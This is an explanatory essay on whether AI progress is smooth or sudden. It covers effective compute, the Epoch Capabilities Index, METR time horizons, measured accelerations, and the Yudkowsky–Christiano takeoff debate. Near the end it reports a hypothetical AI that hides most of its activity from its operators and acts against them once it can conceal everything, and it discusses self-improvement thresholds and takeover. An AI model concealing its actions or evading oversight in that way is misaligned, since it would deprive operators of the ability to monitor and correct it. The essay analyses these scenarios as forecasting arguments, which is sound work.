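# Whether AI progress is a smooth curve or a sudden singularity, and what rising research costs imply

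## What AI progress is made of and how it is measured

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is growth in what AI systems can do. Forecasters disagree about whether AI will keep improving along a steady curve, speed up, or jump. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI's boost to the productivity of AI research grows faster than the cost of each further advance.

The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which produce text, computer code and commands by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the process of setting them. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

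### What goes into a frontier model

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Increasing it requires a larger number of specialised chips or running the same chips for longer. Training data consists of text and code that people have written and, increasingly, material that other models have generated. The field uses "algorithms" loosely to mean the rest of the recipe, such as the layout of the network and the rule for adjusting its weights. Much of the work on the recipe is dull. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of working out how much code to put in the training mix.

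Better recipes come from research, which takes both labour and chips. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) breaks the work into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. The people or AI systems doing this work supply the research labour. Experiments also need chips, because they usually involve training a model, often a small one, to see whether some change helps. Most of these models never become products. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company needs both ideas worth testing and spare chips to find out which ones are good. Research effort means the two inputs combined. Outsiders know little about how companies divide their chips between experiments and everything else. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development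 inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report three things, one of which is compute allocation.

Training has two main stages. The first, pretraining, starts from random weights. As Greene (2026) describes in *Compression and Intelligence*, the model takes a sequence of text and assigns probabilities to each next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The training algorithm scores how well the model predicted the token that actually came next, then adjusts the weights to make the true sequence a little more probable. Many repetitions produce a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but makes a poor assistant.

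In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write working code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant. It suits mathematics and programming best, because a computer can check the answers. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge, and post-training (reinforcement learning plus some training on worked examples) gives it access to that knowledge. The software around the model, known as a harness, lets the model apply it, for instance by running programs.

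Since 2024, companies have also built reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Training compute does not include the extra computing power these models use to answer each question.

### Why a better algorithm acts like more chips

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations, and over the next year its researchers find a training method that reaches the same performance with a third of the compute. Algorithmic efficiency has then tripled, so 10^25 operations now produce a model that would have taken 3 × 10^25 operations with the old method. If the company also uses four times as much training compute, the new model has 4 × 3 = 12 times the effective compute of the old one.

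The threefold gain in this example came from research and needed no new chips for the final training run. This is important to the argument about acceleration because chip factories and power stations take years to build, whereas a new recipe is software that a company can use in its next run.

Researchers can't measure algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it by comparing older and newer models that perform about equally well and estimating how much less compute the newer ones needed. The result therefore depends on how they measure performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), for example, derives its estimate from benchmark scores.

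### Measuring what comes out

The most direct measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". If that was 0.5, the loss for this token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, or 0.69. At a probability of 0.25 the loss is 1.39, and at 0.9 it is only 0.11. The average over all the tokens in a test text is the model's loss, also known as log-perplexity. (Perplexity undoes the logarithm. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, as if the model were constantly hesitating between two equally likely tokens.)

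With base-2 logarithms, the same average is in bits, and it equals the number of bits per token that someone who has the model would need to store the text without loss. Predicting text well is therefore equivalent to compressing it well, which is why OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor. The essay also includes OpenAI's own loss figures. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), these figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of training.

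Loss is hard to saturate, and Kaplan values it for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it leaves out reinforcement learning altogether. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 sit close together on OpenAI's chart, although almost three years separate them. Hardly anyone would call the two equally capable. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, because companies split text into tokens differently and train on different data. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*: a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

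Benchmarks come closer to measuring what people care about. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, and the score is usually the share a model gets right. Each benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%, and scores in either range can't distinguish a good model from a better one.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, builds it from 41 benchmarks. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets one number for capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, for how quickly scores on it climb as models improve. The expected score is then

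score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

and a computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Take a slope of 0.1, purely for illustration. A model 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, one 30 points above 95%, and one 40 points above 98%. The last ten points of capability barely move the score on this benchmark, so evidence about them has to come from harder ones. Overlap holds the scale together. If one model took an easy test and a medium one, and another took the medium test and a hard one, their results on the medium test link all three.

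The ECI has no maximum, and its units are arbitrary, like those of the Elo ratings that rank chess players. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives two fixed points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI acknowledges that a specialised model can get a low ECI despite being excellent in its own field.

Ivanov measured how much ECI rises without an improvement in loss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Among models with equally good base-model loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year at which the best open-weight models were improving. The uncertainty range for that share is wide (35% to 75%), but even at the low end, a large part of the improvement would not appear in loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading companies' closed models.

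METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure with more natural units. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR built the version behind its best-known chart. METR wrote 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, each with an automatic scorer. It paid software engineers to make timed attempts, typically about four per task, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable human times and used an expert's estimate instead. It then had each AI attempt the tasks repeatedly and fitted a curve showing how the AI's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

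For GPT-4 that point is 4 minutes, meaning that it has an even chance of completing a task that takes a professional 4 minutes. The figure does not depend on how long GPT-4 itself takes.

The measure gets noisy for the longest tasks, because there are few of them and more of their human completion times are guesses. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The full title of METR's update for the last quarter of the year, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also says that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

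### Logarithmic scales and doubling times

Going from 4 minutes to 12 hours is a 180-fold increase, so on an ordinary chart the early models would all lie along the bottom. METR's chart therefore uses a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples. The distance from 4 minutes to 40 minutes is the same as the distance from 40 to 400.

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its graph gets steeper and steeper on an ordinary scale but is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the doubling time describes the slope of that line. Something that grows tenfold a year doubles about every 3.6 months, and something that grows threefold a year doubles about every seven and a half months. If the doubling time gets shorter, the line bends upwards even on the logarithmic scale, which is what people usually mean when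 they say an exponential trend has accelerated.

Logarithms also make some errors less harmful. If every human time in METR's data were too long by the same factor, all the points would shift by the same distance and the slope would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found roughly this pattern after reworking the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend deserves more trust than any single model's horizon.

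The choice of scale can also affect whether a trend looks linear or exponential. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon before comparing its trend with ECI's, because the logged values are approximately linear over time. If the logged values grew exponentially, the time horizon in hours would follow a double exponential. Loss is already a logarithm, so when it falls at a steady rate, perplexity shrinks by a constant percentage. "Steady progress" could therefore mean gaining a constant number of ECI points a year or doubling the time horizon at regular intervals, and people who agree on every data point can still disagree about whether to call the trend linear or exponential.

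A deeper worry is that benchmark data may only rank models, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*. If so, the data can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, and they cannot clearly show whether progress is accelerating. The time horizon partly avoids this problem because hours are real units, but an equal multiple of hours need not be an equal step in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in how hard they are for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The objection seems right about the fine detail of the curves, but it is weaker against large changes that appear on several differently constructed measures.

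### Models that help to build models

Frontier models now do part of the work of producing their successors. They write and debug code for experiments, generate training data and help to analyse results, and Chan and colleagues cite early evidence that they can sometimes predict better than human experts which of two research ideas will work. This creates a feedback loop in which a better model does more or better research, the research raises algorithmic efficiency, and the next training run yields a more capable model for the same compute, which then joins the research. Copies of a model can work in parallel and around the clock as long as there are chips to run them on. The loop already has measurable effects. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of a recent speed-up in that company's research to AI. Several constraints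 still slow the loop. Experiments need chips and time however fast a model writes the code, companies take a while to fit new tools into their work, and the easiest improvements to find are already in use.

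## What smooth, fast and discontinuous progress mean

People who call AI progress smooth may mean that no single step breaks the trend, that progress is slow, or that anyone could have predicted it. These are separate claims, but people can easily argue for one and then conclude another.

A quantity that grows 1% a day is about 38 times as large after a year. That is fast by the standards of almost any technology, but it is also smooth, because no day stands out from the others. Progress can also be discontinuous without being large. If a quantity has grown 1% a year for decades and one invention raises it by 12% overnight, it gains more than eleven years' worth of progress at once, even though 12% is a small change. Smooth progress is not necessarily predictable, since a curve with no jumps can steepen at a time nobody foresaw. A jump may also be widely expected, for example when a company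 announces a much larger training run in advance.

### Competing definitions

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, defines a discontinuity as an advance that lands well above the past trend on some measure. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) The size of a discontinuity is the number of years it would have taken to make the same improvement at the earlier rate of progress. For example, a 2007 chess program raised the top computer rating by a little over five years' worth of progress at once. Discontinuities of more than about ten years seem to be rare in technology, and AI Impacts had verified only around five cases.

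It deals separately with measures that start from zero. For example, when the factory finished the first Xootr scooter, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one. That counts as infinitely many years of progress, even though the change is uninteresting.

Measuring a discontinuity in years of progress makes its size depend on how fast the field was already moving. AI time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, so a single release that multiplied the horizon by ten would count as only a one-year discontinuity. A ten-year discontinuity would have to multiply it by ten billion. The absence of a large discontinuity is therefore weak reassurance in a field that moves this quickly.

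In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) classifies takeoffs by how long machines take to go from roughly human-level general intelligence to far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The starting point is hard to identify. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects time horizons on different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a model may be far above human level at one job and very bad at another.

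*Takeoff Speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines takeoff by growth in world economic output and avoids the phrase "human level". Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling in four years before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and likewise completes an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. "Slow" is an odd word for this, since doubling in four years means growing 19% a year, against about 3% today. Anyone could check the definition afterwards from economic statistics, but output is a late indicator because a company could have a vastly better system for months before it affected what factories and offices produce.

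The same curve can fit definitions that sound contradictory. Suppose world output doubles in eight years, then in four years, two years, one year, six months, and so on. Christiano would call this takeoff slow because the four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling. But 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to 16, so output in the mathematical model reaches infinity after sixteen years. That makes it a singularity, even though output never jumps along the way. Bostrom might call the same takeoff fast, depending on where on the curve AI reached human level.

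Some writers also call progress discontinuous when its growth rate changes suddenly but its level does not. "Bend" is a clearer word for this. At a bend, progress is still at the level the old trend predicted, and it departs from that trend gradually afterwards. AI Impacts similarly argues that an intelligence explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last.

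### Why the verdict depends on the measure

The same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. Under the Elo system in chess, a player rated d points above an opponent has odds of 10^(d/400) to 1, counting draws as half a win. If the best program gains 50 points every year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by 33% a year.

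Then a program arrives that is 250 points stronger than the last. On the rating chart, that is five years of progress. On the odds chart, it multiplies the odds by 4.2, which is almost thirteen years of progress if last year's gain is extended in a straight line, but five if it is extended as an exponential. The arithmetic is correct in each case, and the result depends on how the past trend is extended. AI Impacts openly uses judgment to make that choice, and it is hard to see how anyone could avoid doing so.

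Reliability gives a more extreme case. Suppose a machine performs a routine step correctly 95% of the time, and its accuracy rises by one percentage point a year. The average number of steps between failures is 1 / (1 − accuracy), so it goes from 20 to 25, 33, 50 and 100, then becomes infinite in the fifth year, when accuracy reaches 100%. After t years, the number is 100 / (5 − t), which is the standard mathematical form of a singularity, even though accuracy has risen steadily. The infinity has practical meaning, since a machine that never fails can do jobs that one with a 1% failure rate can't, but it isn't evidence of unlimited intelligence.

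Time horizons are partly a measure of this kind. If a model had a constant risk of making a mistake it couldn't recover from for each hour of human work in a task, its 50% horizon would be 0.69 divided by that risk, so halving the risk would double the horizon. A model that could recover from all its mistakes would have an infinite horizon.

Lewis objects that AI capability has no scale with equal units. This objection is weakest when the person making a claim states which measure they are using and how they extend the old trend.

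### Thresholds and the dispute over "emergent abilities"

AI researchers have previously debated whether abilities improve smoothly or suddenly as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lacked it and large ones had it. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. The change seemed impossible to predict from the smaller models.

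Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring caused most of this. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is p^10. The score is 0.1% when p is 50%, 11% when p is 80%, 35% when p is 90% and 90% when p is 99%. As p improves steadily, the score therefore stays nearly flat for a long stretch and then climbs steeply. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined on a large collection of tasks appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing or close to it. When they gave partial credit, the curves became much smoother.

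The reply explains the shape of the charts, but the thresholds still matter. A bank can't use a sum with nine correct digits out of ten, so for the bank, the ability to do the sum can arrive quite suddenly while the underlying skill improves at the same rate as before.

Scores on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 have recently climbed steeply. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported at the test's launch that humans could solve all of its environments, while frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, November 2026). It scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so almost thirty points depended on the software around the model.

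Whether the rise from 1% to 70% required a jump in ability depends on how steep the benchmark is. In the ECI formula, a climb from 1% to 70.3% takes about 5.5 / a points of capability, where a is the benchmark's slope. With a slope of 0.5, that is 11 points, or slightly more than eight months of progress at the rate of 2024 and 2025. With a slope of 0.1, it is 55 points, or three and a half years of progress in eight months. We can't tell from two scores which slope is right. But none of the general measures rose by close to three and a half years' worth of progress in those eight months, so ability probably rose smoothly past a threshold.

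AI models have not yet reached some thresholds. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. The number of models that meet such a standard can stay at zero through years of improvement. When the first model passes, the count will go from zero to one, much as it did with the scooters.

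### The bend of 2024

The best-documented change of pace is in the ECI. Epoch AI took the 17 models that had set a new record, out of 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025, and compared how well the records fit a single straight line and two lines joined at whichever date fit best. That date was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 points a year after it, an increase of about 85%, which Epoch AI rounds up to 90% in its summary.

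The data support a change of pace better than they support those exact numbers. When Epoch AI resampled the record-setters, the two-line version scored better 90% of the time on one standard criterion and about 80% of the time on a stricter one. The speed-up could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and it could have begun anytime from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI also did not compare the two lines with a smoothly accelerating curve, which might have fitted just as well.

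This analysis could not have found a jump, because it forced the two lines to meet. The frontier was only 0.6 points above the old line, extended, a month after the bend and seven points above it after a year.

Epoch AI's later report, from April 2026, did allow for a jump. It tried eight shapes, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity, fitting each to early data and scoring its predictions for the next six months. On the ECI, time horizons and a mathematics index, the best predictions came from two unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. The two lines show a jump as well as a bend, although several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well.

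OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released in December 2024, made the largest single gain in the ECI record since GPT-4. It scored 142.3, up from the previous best of 136.4, which o1-mini had set three months earlier. The jump was still modest, because the same gain would have taken about eight and a half months at the old rate of 8.3 points a year.

Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth measure, built from a programming benchmark called WeirdML. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained for much. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could easily be missed. But the result fits Epoch AI's own suspicion that the speed-up may be strongest in easily checked fields such as mathematics and programming.

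*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also estimates that progress sped up in April 2024, by a factor of 1.95, just short of the twofold threshold its method uses to declare an acceleration. This is limited corroboration because the ECI grew out of that paper. Time horizons are a better check because they come from different tasks and a different method.

### Shortening doublings in the time horizon

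In March 2025, METR first estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By August, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 so far. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. The horizon used to grow a little over threefold a year, and it now grows tenfold.

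The comparison is partly between different sets of tasks. METR warned in May 2026 that readings above 16 hours were unreliable on the old set, and the November estimate uses new, longer tasks. But the direction has been the same at every update, so the time horizon is a fairly clear case of a trend that has bent, probably more than once.

The time horizon has not jumped by much. In METR's older data, which Epoch AI reproduces, GPT-4 has a horizon of 5.4 minutes and a version of GPT-3.5 has one of 0.6 minutes. That ninefold increase is 3.2 doublings, or 1.8 years of progress at one doubling every 210 days. This is far less than ten years of progress, even though many people remember GPT-4 as a shock. The large reinforcement-learning runs of 2025 did not produce a very large jump either, as ryan_greenblatt noted at the time.

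The chart may be a better guide to ability than to task length. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with human time. After rescaling, these ability scores almost matched the horizons from the standard method, and did so more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons. The overall shape of the trend therefore seems sound despite the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. This evidence doesn't extend to the newest tasks. Very long tasks could include another flat stretch, or a steep one, and the chart would then bend because of the tasks rather than the models.

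Even without jumps, progress has been hard to predict. ryan_greenblatt thought there were reasonably good arguments for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 arrived that month with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

Others erred in the opposite direction. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) treats progress as a series of S-curves, each of which starts slowly, steepens and levels off. It claimed that the curve for base models passed its steepest point just after OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, that the curve for reasoning would soon do the same, and that capabilities would then plateau unless another breakthrough came. Nine months after the paper was published, the doubling time was shorter than ever. One could rescue the theory by calling something that happened in 2026 a breakthrough, but then it gives little help in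 forecasting. The paper also tested its curves on the same data used to fit them, which is much easier than predicting how new models will perform. METR cautions more generally that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can move the predicted ceiling enormously.

All of this concerns tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

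*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Extending METR's trend with ECI scores gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work, which would put that estimate at about 12 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. The 26.7-hour figure is converted from ECI scores, not measured by METR, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Even so, a gap this large is good evidence that the rapid doublings do not describe everyday research work.

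AI systems' research judgment may have started improving faster in late 2025, though. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, and reports the result as a compute multiplier. A single exponential fits poorly, because the early and late models lie above the line and the middle ones below it. A statistical search for the best breakpoint picked 11 December 2025, the release date of GPT-5.2. With the break fixed there, the multiplier has since doubled every 2.3 to 4.8 months. Plotting the multiplier against ECI, a measure of general capability, instead of time also shows a change in trend at GPT-5.2, so faster general progress can't be the whole explanation.

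### The step at Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the best candidate for a recent jump. METR's chart was little help in estimating the jump's size because the model was at the top of the range that the old tasks could measure. Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, the AECI, does not have this limit. According to the system card for Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, AECI scores had been rising by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it.

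Opus 4.7 followed nine days later and scored only one point above the old trend line. This made the step look like a one-off, perhaps caused by a larger class of model, and it was reasonable to expect progress to continue at its former pace.

Later models make that less likely. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the acceleration found in METR's study of Anthropic. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the AECI scores from that study. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits the scores well, while a jump with no change of slope does not. This is a forum user's reading of a few points, with some guesswork about which unnamed models belong to the Mythos family, so it should not carry much weight on its own. But Epoch AI found the same pattern when reasoning models arrived, with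 a step worth some months followed by a steeper line.

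## Arguments for and against a sudden jump

Up to 2026, AI progress has changed pace and made a few modest jumps, but none worth ten years of progress. People who expect a much larger jump mostly argue from the nature of intelligence, and they don't think a smooth past rules one out. The best-known debate between the two sides took place in an online chat in September 2021, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), went through Paul Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* point by point and then argued about it with him directly. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), is ill-tempered in places, but it contains most of the main arguments, stated bluntly.

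### Humans and chimpanzees

Human and chimpanzee brains consist of much the same parts, and evolution needed relatively few genetic changes to produce the difference. Yet only humans build nuclear reactors. If a small change to a brain can matter that much, a small change to an AI system might too. Developers could then go from a system about as useful as a chimpanzee to one comparable to a human without building anything in between.

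Christiano replies that evolution selects for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and that traits that aren't selected for can change abruptly. AI developers aim directly for usefulness, so they should produce partly useful versions along the way. AI Impacts adds that selection for human-like success could probably have produced an animal with a chimpanzee-sized brain that did human things somewhat badly.

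It is also unclear how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from individual intelligence. People inherit thousands of years of other people's discoveries, mostly through language. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) calls this difference a step from zero to one that cannot happen again. A language model already starts with a large share of human culture in its training data. But copies of an AI might pool what they learn far better than people do, so another step of this kind may be possible.

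Yudkowsky argues that evolution added a few genes to an animal suited to chimpanzee problems and got one that could eventually do nuclear physics. He concludes that the possible designs for a mind include some where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability", and that AI researchers could find one too. He thinks this holds regardless of what evolution was aiming at.

Christiano also answered in terms of probability. Suppose intelligence is an ordinary technology, and let p be the chance that evolution, which does not select for usefulness, would still have produced a leap like the human one. Then the human leap can multiply the odds that intelligence is special by at most 1/p. The odds at most double if p is 50%, but could rise twentyfold if p is 5%. Yudkowsky replied that theories which explain away the few awkward data points often don't deserve much prior probability. That amounts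 to saying that p is small, though neither he nor Christiano gave a number.

The evolutionary argument shows that a leap is possible, but not that AI will make one. So far, language models have become more general gradually. In 2021 Yudkowsky considered GPT-3 less deeply general than a chimpanzee and described it as memorising shallow patterns across a very wide range of subjects. That description fits the models of 2026 much less well, yet no single step since 2021 has been large.

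### One missing idea

General intelligence may depend on a single idea, or very few, and systems without it may stay narrow however much money goes into them. The first team to find the idea would then get general ability more or less at once. AI Impacts gives some reasons to take this seriously, including that evolution found intelligence fairly quickly and that the mental moves needed to play Go might be nearly all that much other intellectual work requires.

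But people have invented many simple things, and few of them caused large jumps. Deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, may also already be the big idea. In that case the remaining work is to add hardware and make adjustments, which normally gives gradual progress.

Yudkowsky's examples of secret ingredients include fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, and two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He said AlphaGo broke the trend in computer Go even though it contained little that was new in AI. Christiano suspected that money explained this. Computer Go had moved from lone programmers to a large, well-funded team, and it is easier to improve things nobody has spent much on. He expected the progress to look reasonable once someone accounted for research spending, though he admitted he didn't know the history in much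 detail. He argued that nobody could achieve a similar jump near human-level AI, because they would be competing with an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars.

AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the deep-learning boom, is another natural candidate for a sudden jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts it only a few years ahead of the previous trend, which covered a very short period.

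Christiano also doubted a sudden jump because he expected the first general systems to be weak. If generality is so valuable, he argued, designers will accept slower, more expensive systems to get it as early as possible. Yudkowsky found this quite plausible but didn't think it would gain much time, since somebody could then give the weak system a hundred times as much computing power.

### A threshold for self-improvement

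Yudkowsky likes to compare a sudden jump in AI progress to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron in a pile of uranium produces 0.999 new ones on average, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations. If each produces 1.001, the million becomes about 22 billion. The two piles are almost identical, and an engineer could quickly turn one into the other.

The argument for a sudden jump in AI is that a system needs people to improve it until it reaches some level of ability, after which it can produce a better successor, which can produce a better one still. A minor upgrade might take a system past that level, and the consequences would be far out of proportion to the upgrade.

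Christiano objected that AI research is already under way before AI contributes to it. He argued that AI systems that are mediocre at research will come before systems that are great at it, and that AI will contribute a little compared with people, then as much as people, then more. He sketched a future in which AI doubles the speed of the whole field, doubles it again six months later, and again three months after that. This would be extremely fast, but each step would build on earlier progress. He compared it to human culture, which overtook genetic evolution when it became as fast, without first becoming infinitely fast.

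One argument against a sudden jump is that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that "before" could mean five days as easily as five years, and he asked what the vertical axis of a progress curve would measure. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their mental tools to building AI, which is a very short time on the scale of evolution.

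Events so far have favoured Christiano on this point. METR estimates that AI accounts for most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research, and people still direct that research. The mediocre stage therefore exists and has lasted much longer than five days. How quickly it ends depends on whether each round of improvement speeds up the next more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down. AI Impacts notes that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough for long enough to dominate everything else, so the existence of this loop is only weak evidence for a sudden jump.

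Christiano's reply doesn't address another version of the threshold argument. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators. If it expected them to catch it, it would do nothing suspicious. Once it could hide everything, it might act immediately. Its behaviour would then change overnight even though its ability to hide had grown smoothly, so smooth capability curves would offer little reassurance. This argument depends on the separate and much-disputed assumption that the AI's aims conflict with those of its operators.

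Christiano conceded that a sudden, or "hard," takeoff would be very likely if people were unable or unwilling to use AI in AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds.

### Unused hardware and data

That concession describes a kind of overhang, meaning a stock of something useful that developers could exploit but don't yet. The usual example is hardware. Searching for a good AI design takes more computing power than training one system, and training a system takes more than running it. So whoever succeeds should own enough chips to run a vast number of copies immediately. An AI company can also add a hundred times as many processors, whereas a brain can't be enlarged that way.

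Data might similarly contribute to a sudden jump. DeepMind's Go systems reached superhuman strength by playing against themselves, and Yudkowsky suggested that somebody could connect that sort of learning to a young general intelligence. The AI would then start with enormous skill in every field that has large datasets, an advantage early humans didn't have.

AI Impacts thinks the argument about copies is confused. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers in a day, but it replaces players that were only slightly worse. Mass copying can therefore amplify a jump that has already happened, but it is hard to see how it could create one. Likewise, if extra hardware gave outsized returns, companies would already have bought it. Christiano made the same point about money. If someone can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would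 have been profitable for someone else to raise half as much to train one that would transform the world without taking it over.

Contrary to what these replies assume, people don't always know that an overhang exists. Companies could have let their models spend much more computing power on each answer well before 2024, but they had not yet trained frontier models to make good use of it. When OpenAI did so with o1, the ECI record jumped, but only by several months' worth of progress, and then climbed more steeply.

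### Why a worse version usually comes first

The general argument for continuity is based on competition. When an improvement is profitable, many people work on it. A slightly worse version is usually easier to make and almost as valuable, so somebody makes that first. When the better version arrives, it is only a small improvement on the best existing one. Christiano thinks this is why most technologies improve gradually, and he expects AI to do the same because so many companies are pursuing the same gains.

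The argument for gradual progress is weakest where it assumes that a slightly less advanced system would be almost as valuable. Yudkowsky asked which company had 95% of Amazon's ideas and now has 10% of its market value, and which cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin and handled 10% as many transactions. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery, but they have had far less than 10% of the human impact on the world.

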